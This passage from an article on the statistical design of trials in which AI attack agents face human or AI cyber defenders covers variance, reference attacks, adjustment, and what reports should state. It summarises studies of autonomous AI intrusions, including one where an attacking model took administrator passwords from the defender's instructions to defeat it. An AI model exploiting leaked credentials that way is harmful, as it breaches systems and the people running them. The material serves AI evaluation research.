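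Luettgau and colleagues recommend *hierarchical models*, which estimate the agents, the teams and the variances together. These models use *partial pooling*: they pull each team's estimate towards the average, and pull harder when there is less evidence about that team. This limits how much one lucky run by an agent can make a team look weak. If a team's single run against an agent ended 30 points above that agent's average, a model with the invented variances would estimate the team's true effect at 30 × 464/564 ≈ 25 points. After five runs with the same average, the estimate would be about 29 points.

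*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four ways of calculating uncertainty in tests of AI models. Methods that ignored the grouping in the data gave biased estimates and could suggest differences between models that were not real. One method that did account for it, resampling whole groups of results, gave estimates that shifted a lot with the amount of data. Hierarchical models were the most stable in the test of AI agents, but evaluators still rarely use them. (The comparison uses the HiBayES software and promotes it, so a test by outsiders would be welcome.)

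Better statistics also matter for trials of a single agent. Luettgau and colleagues point out that developers' safety policies often define a score at which a model is considered dangerous, and that a result just above or below that threshold means little without a measure of uncertainty. With one agent, there is no second score to subtract, so none of the variation between defenders cancels out. Six teams with one run each would give a standard error of √(564/6) ≈ 9.7 points, so an agent that scored 45 could easily have a true score above a threshold of 50.

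A hierarchical model can't make up for a lack of teams, because the teams in the trial are used to estimate how much teams vary. If the results of six teams have a standard deviation of 20 points, the true standard deviation for all such teams could be anywhere from about 12 to 49. Adding variances from earlier trials to the model can narrow this range, but only if somebody has published them. Hillis and Schartz complain that radiologists rarely publish theirs.

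## How trials can measure and allow for defender skill

Testing both agents against the same teams is the best protection against differences in skill, but it isn't always possible. For example, a developer may want to compare this year's agent with last year's, which faced different defenders. If each agent in the invented trial faces its own six teams, the measured gap between the agents has a standard error of 13.7 points, which is larger than the true gap of 10 points. Organisers can reduce this error by measuring each team's skill and adjusting for it, or by making the teams more similar in skill.

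### A reference attack for every team

A *reference attack* is a fixed attack that every team faces before its scored run, to measure all the teams' skill on one scale. This work sample can range from an hour with a queue of recorded alerts to a full intrusion.

A recorded attack is identical for every team, but it doesn't react when a defender isolates a machine, so it measures detection better than containment. An automated attacker does react. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used an attack program called Lore, which logs which of its actions succeeded. Organisers can compare such a log with what a team noticed. The study also restored the network to the same saved state before each run.

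The attack has to be moderately hard, because scores can't distinguish teams if every team stops it or none does. It also has to stay secret, or later teams will have heard about it. Each team should face it together, since individual scores would miss differences in teamwork.

A questionnaire about experience costs less, but a work sample is likely to predict results better. It uses the same abilities as the scored run and picks up things that aren't on a CV, such as whether the team already knows the software. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* offers a rough guide from medicine, where patients' scores before treatment mostly correlate at 0.4 to 0.6 with later scores on the same measure. In the invented trial, a work sample that correlated at 0.4 to 0.6 with teams' scores would correlate at about 0.5 to 0.7 with their skill, because interaction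 and chance also affect the scores. The correlation of 0.3 assumed for experience was lower than this, and even that was generous.

A short test loses much of this advantage. Suppose analysts catch 70% of real attacks on average, and their true hit rates have a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points, as in the Cry Wolf experiment. Luck then limits the correlation between test scores and true hit rates to 0.71 with six real attacks in the queue, compared with 0.91 with 30.

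### Adjusting for the score

Technology companies use the same kind of adjustment in experiments on their users, and *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives it. For each agent,

adjusted average = raw average − θ × (reference average of its teams − reference average of all teams).

θ is the slope of the line that best predicts scored results from reference results. Suppose the reference attack completed 40% of its path against agent A's teams and 60% against agent B's, so A drew the stronger defenders. A then scored 48 and B scored 52. If θ is 0.5, A's adjusted average is 48 − 0.5 × (40 − 50) = 53 and B's is 52 − 0.5 × (60 − 50) = 47. A looked slightly weaker before the adjustment and is 6 points ahead after it.

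If the measure has a correlation of r with skill, adjustment removes a share r² of the between-defender variance D. The interaction I and the chance variance R stay as they were, so the standard error becomes

√[2((1 − r²)D + I + R)/n].

With r = 0.3, D falls from 400 to 364 and the error from 13.7 to 13.3 points. With r = 0.7, D falls to 204 and the error to 11.1.

| Correlation of the measure with skill | Standard error, six teams per agent | Weaker agent ahead | Teams per agent for 80% power |
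|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 points | 23% | 89 |
| 0.3 | 13.3 points | 23% | 83 |
| 0.5 | 12.4 points | 21% | 73 |
| 0.7 | 11.1 points | 18% | 58 |
| 0.84 | 9.7 points | 15% | 44 |
| 1 | 7.4 points | 9% | 26 |

A questionnaire with a correlation of 0.3 is therefore nearly useless for this purpose. A full-length reference attack would reach the correlation of 0.84 if its interaction and chance variances matched the agents', since √(400/564) ≈ 0.84.

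If both agents are available, a full-length reference attack is still a poor use of a team's day. When 12 teams each defend one reference run and one scored run, the error is 9.7 points. If each team defends against agents A and B instead, the number of runs is the same but the error is 5.2 points. Reference attacks are most worthwhile when they are short, or when they link trials in different years or organisations. They can also show whether defenders have improved between trials, for example because they now have better AI assistants.

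The figures in the table assume that organisers already know θ, perhaps from an earlier trial. If they must estimate it from the same 12 teams, the errors grow by about 6% on average. A measure whose correlation with skill is 0.7 then gives an error of 11.7 points, and one with a correlation of 0.3 gives 14.1, which is worse than no adjustment. The rule in *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance* that adjustment never increases the variance is exact only for large samples. With 12 teams, a measure needs a correlation of about 0.4 to be worth using.

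Organisers can skip the slope and subtract each team's reference score from its result, but *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance*, a simulation study of medical trials, advises against this when the two scores have only a small or moderate correlation. If the correlation is 0.3 and both scores vary equally, subtraction makes the variance 40% higher than that of the unadjusted result.

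Even with a perfect measure of skill, the adjustment leaves an error of 7.4 points. It gives each team one number and applies it the same way whichever agent the team faced, so it can't remove the interaction between team and agent.

A poorly chosen reference attack can make adjusted scores less accurate than unadjusted ones. In the earlier example of defending styles, quick isolators were good against the fast agent and bad against the quiet one. Organisers who used a fast, noisy reference attack would rate isolators as strong defenders. If the quiet agent then happened to face mostly isolators, the adjustment would raise its score for beating strong teams, even though these were the teams it beats most easily. Using two reference attacks, one fast and one quiet, would reveal the problem, and organisers could report results for each style separately.

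### Matching, selecting and equalising

Organisers can also use reference scores to match teams before the scored runs. They rank all 12 teams, pair neighbours, and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair faces agent A. If the reference score correlates 0.7 with skill and both teams in each pair have the same score, the error is again 11.1 points, and organisers don't have to estimate a slope. But every team must finish the reference attack before the first scored run, some neighbours in a group of 12 will have scores that are far apart, and a team that drops out leaves its partner without a match.

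*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a looser version, in which researchers measure expertise and then randomise within groups of similar people. Its guidelines are for experiments that give some participants access to AI, but the reasoning also applies to defenders.

Selecting a narrow band of defenders is more wasteful. Suppose organisers test 60 teams with the same measure and keep the 12 in the middle. Because the measure is imperfect, the true skill of those 12 still varies, and the error is about 11.1 points. The organisers have turned away 48 teams to get the precision they could have had by recruiting any 12 and adjusting. Using the same measure to select, match and adjust doesn't help much either, because each step removes the same part of D.

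Giving every team the same network, software and permission to isolate machines removes a different part of D. If differences in these caused half of D in the invented trial, equalizing them would cut the error to 11.0 points without any test of skill. Then adjusting for a measure that correlates 0.7 with the remaining differences would cut it to 9.4.

*TasteVal* (2026), a comparison of AI systems with human researchers, gave its 24 experts the same coding agent, computing budget and time limit, and paid each of them to read about their field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Giving defenders a similar period to learn the network and its software would prevent a trial from mainly measuring who had used them before. This would take extra days, and a team would still be worse with the new software than with its own.

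Equal shift times mainly remove the bias that arises when one agent faces more tired defenders than the other. If each team faces both agents, organisers can send agent A first against half the teams and agent B first against the rest. Overnight runs also need a single rule for breaks and handovers. These measures have few drawbacks beyond reduced flexibility, but a fixed schedule is difficult when one run lasts five hours and the next fifteen.

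### A narrow panel or a representative one

Using defenders of similar skill makes a trial more precise, but few organisations may have defenders like them. This is a serious objection because the gap between two agents' success rates can depend on how good the defenders are. In the earlier example with odds, the gap was 69 percentage points against strong teams and 24 against weak ones. A trial with only strong teams could measure the 69-point gap precisely and still mislead a company with a weak team.

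The right panel of defenders depends on what the organisers want to know. A developer comparing how well two models evade competent defenders can use a narrow panel, made up of teams with similar skill. If the standard deviation among those teams were 5 points, the trial would need 30 teams per agent instead of 89. Strong defenders also prevent both agents from winning every run, a result that would hide the difference between them.

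A government that wants to know how many hospitals an agent could break into needs to test it against teams like those in hospitals, including the weak ones. Testing it only against strong defenders would make the estimate too low. One of the two organisations in CISA's assessments detected nothing, and a panel of experts would not represent an organisation like that.

*TasteVal* has a narrow panel by design, because it compares AI with human experts. For each task, it keeps only the best of at least two human attempts. This would be a poor way to describe typical defenders, because if results follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, or about 13 points in the invented trial.

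As a compromise, organisers can recruit teams from several skill bands and report each band separately. Readers can then weight the bands to match their own sector. If six weak and six strong teams all face both agents, the standard error is 7.4 points for the gap between the agents in each band, and 10.5 points for the difference between the two gaps. Organisers could estimate each gap roughly, but they probably couldn't tell whether the gap changes with skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that testing for this kind of change takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect.

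*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that participants in such studies vary too much in aptitude and motivation for statistical power to be a sensible goal, and recommends detailed description instead of formal tests. The guidelines, by contrast, recommend p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. This threshold would raise the number of teams needed in the invented trial from 89 to 151 per agent, or from 26 to 44 if both agents faced the same teams.

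Neither position suits a trial with six teams well. The stricter threshold is impractical with so few teams, and a detailed account of six intrusions can show how an agent escaped but not whether it would escape more often than another agent. Organisers can publish the account with the measured gap and its margin of error, without claiming that either agent is better.

### AI defenders as a repeatable substitute

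Organisers can reset an AI defender, so agents A and B could each attack the same one 30 times. This would cut the standard error of the gap between them against that defender to 2.6 points. As an estimate of the average gap against all defenders, however, the result would have an error of 11.6 points, because repeated attacks on one defender don't average out the interaction between agent and defender. Even this figure assumes that the AI is as typical as a randomly chosen human team.

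In April 2026, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reported on attacks by Claude Opus 4.6 against the same networks with and without an AI defender. On a company network with no defender, the attacker took control of 11 of 13 machines in about four hours. It took 6 machines in 12 hours against another copy of Opus 4.6, and 11 in under five hours against alias2-mini, a much smaller model that locked itself out of its own machine. On a military network, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take everything when there was no defender, and it took nothing from either defender in sessions of five to seven hours.

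According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced attackers' success to 0–55%, but that figure excludes the failure of alias2-mini and some weak results on another range. On that other range, an attacker facing no defender captured 20 of 30 hidden strings of text. With a defender on a single machine, it captured 18 to 21. Defenders with control of all 30 machines reduced this to zero, but by making every server unreachable, which would also stop a real company from working.

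Two months later, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) used the same company and military networks for 20 runs. Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every run and imitated five state-backed hacking groups in turn. Each imitation faced each defending model once on each network. All ten runs on the company network ended in compromise and none of the ten on the military network did, regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which model defended.

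The network clearly mattered a great deal. The company network had few internal barriers and passwords that the attacker could find or guess, while the military network had strict barriers between its parts. But the runs lasted only about six hours, and an attacker had needed far longer to take the whole military network even when no one was defending it, so defenders there probably had little chance to make a difference.

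The yes-or-no outcome also hides differences between the defenders. This table gives the number of machines that the attacker took over on the company network:

| Group imitated | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 (Russia) | 6 | 12 |
| APT29 (Russia) | 3 | 6 |
| APT41 (China) | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 (Russia) | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 4.6 | 9.8 |

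Every imitation took more machines from alias2-mini. The choice of defender accounts for about 61% of the variance in this table, so Balassone and colleagues overstate the network's role when they call it the sole determinant of the strategic outcome. The scoring was also inconsistent. When the imitation of APT44 took two machines from Opus 4.6 on the company network, this counted as a compromise, but when it took two from alias2-mini on the military network, this counted as a successful defence because the defender's session had already ended.

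The ranking of the attackers by damage also changed with the defender. The imitation of Lazarus did the most damage against Opus 4.6, and the imitation of APT28 did the most against alias2-mini. Each pairing had only one run, so this may be an interaction between attacker and defender or just luck. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* acknowledges that an AI defender's actions vary from run to run and that single runs are not enough.

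Neither experiment can show how much human defenders differ, because the defenders were two models rather than people. The models' worst mistakes, such as locking themselves out, may be rarer or more common among people. The result also comes from only two networks, one attacking model and a time limit that favoured the defence on one of the networks, so it doesn't show that a good network makes human skill irrelevant.

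In a small trial, Nyberg and colleagues directly compared people with automated defenders that were not language models. Lore, the attacker, targeted a network of 37 virtual machines for two hours, either directly or by wandering, while simulated employees worked on the network. The defender could shut down or isolate machines. The table gives the total harm from the attack and from the disruption the defence caused.

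| Defender | Direct attacker | Wandering attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Program with a fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Better of two trained programs | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Without a defender, the wandering attacker caused nearly four times as many points to be lost as the direct one. The ratio was about 1.5 against the better trained program, and the losses were about the same against people. Only three people faced the direct attacker and two the wandering one, so the true losses with human defenders could easily differ by a thousand points, but almost certainly not by the 8,000 seen without a defender. The programs lost many points by shutting down machines after false alarms, a mistake the people were better at avoiding. A trial with only automated defenders could therefore have given a wrong idea of how much more dangerous one attacker was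 than the other.

AI defenders are most useful before the runs with human defenders. They can show whether a range is too easy or too hard, and repeated runs against the same one can give a first estimate of how much results vary by chance. Organisers have to keep the attacker and defender on separate computers, because in one run in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* the attacker found administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to get past its defences.

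### What a report should state about its defenders

Researchers who test AI often say very little about the people they compare it with. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 tests of AI systems that interpret images. Of the 49 that included human results, only one stated a time limit. Medicine has had reporting rules for longer, and they apply well to defenders because a defender's skill affects a run much as a surgeon's skill affects an operation. Under the additional CONSORT rules for treatments other than drugs, reprinted in *Revised STandards for Reporting Interventions in Clinical Trials of Acupuncture (STRICTA)*, researchers should report how they chose the people who gave the treatment. But having rules doesn't ensure that researchers follow them. *Assessment of the reporting quality of randomised controlled trials of massage* found that massage trials reported on average only 10% of the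 items in these additional rules.

*Quality of reporting internal and external validity data from randomized controlled trials* examined trials of heart stents. It checked how many doctors performed the procedure, how many patients each one treated, and whether the analysis allowed for patients who shared a doctor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in AI, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they had. Adapted to attack agents, these rules suggest that a trial report should state:

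- the kind of organisation the defenders are meant to represent, how the organisers recruited them, and how many they rejected or lost
- the number of teams and people, what they do in their normal jobs, and whether they had worked together before
- which teams faced which agent, in what order, how many times, and how the organisers decided this
- each team's score on the reference attack, with a description of the attack and its correlation with the scored results
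- the network, the software, the time allowed to learn them, and what defenders could do without permission
- the instructions and incentives, including any penalty for false alarms or interrupted services
- start times, hours on duty, breaks and handovers
- each team's result in every run, and estimates of the between-defender, interaction and chance variances

If some defenders are AI agents, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds the model and its version, the date of access, the temperature setting, the number of attempts allowed and the cost of each task. The date matters because a company may change or withdraw a model that a later trial would need for a fair comparison.

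Individual scores could embarrass a team's employer, so organisers may have to remove names and change small details. They should still publish the numbers, because other organisations need the variances to plan their own trials.

The main result can then be stated in one sentence, such as this one for the invented trial: "Against 12 hospital security teams, six per agent, agent A completed 10 points more of the attack path than agent B after adjustment for a reference attack, with a 95% interval from −17 to 37." This shows who the defenders were, that no team faced both agents, and that B may well be the more dangerous agent.
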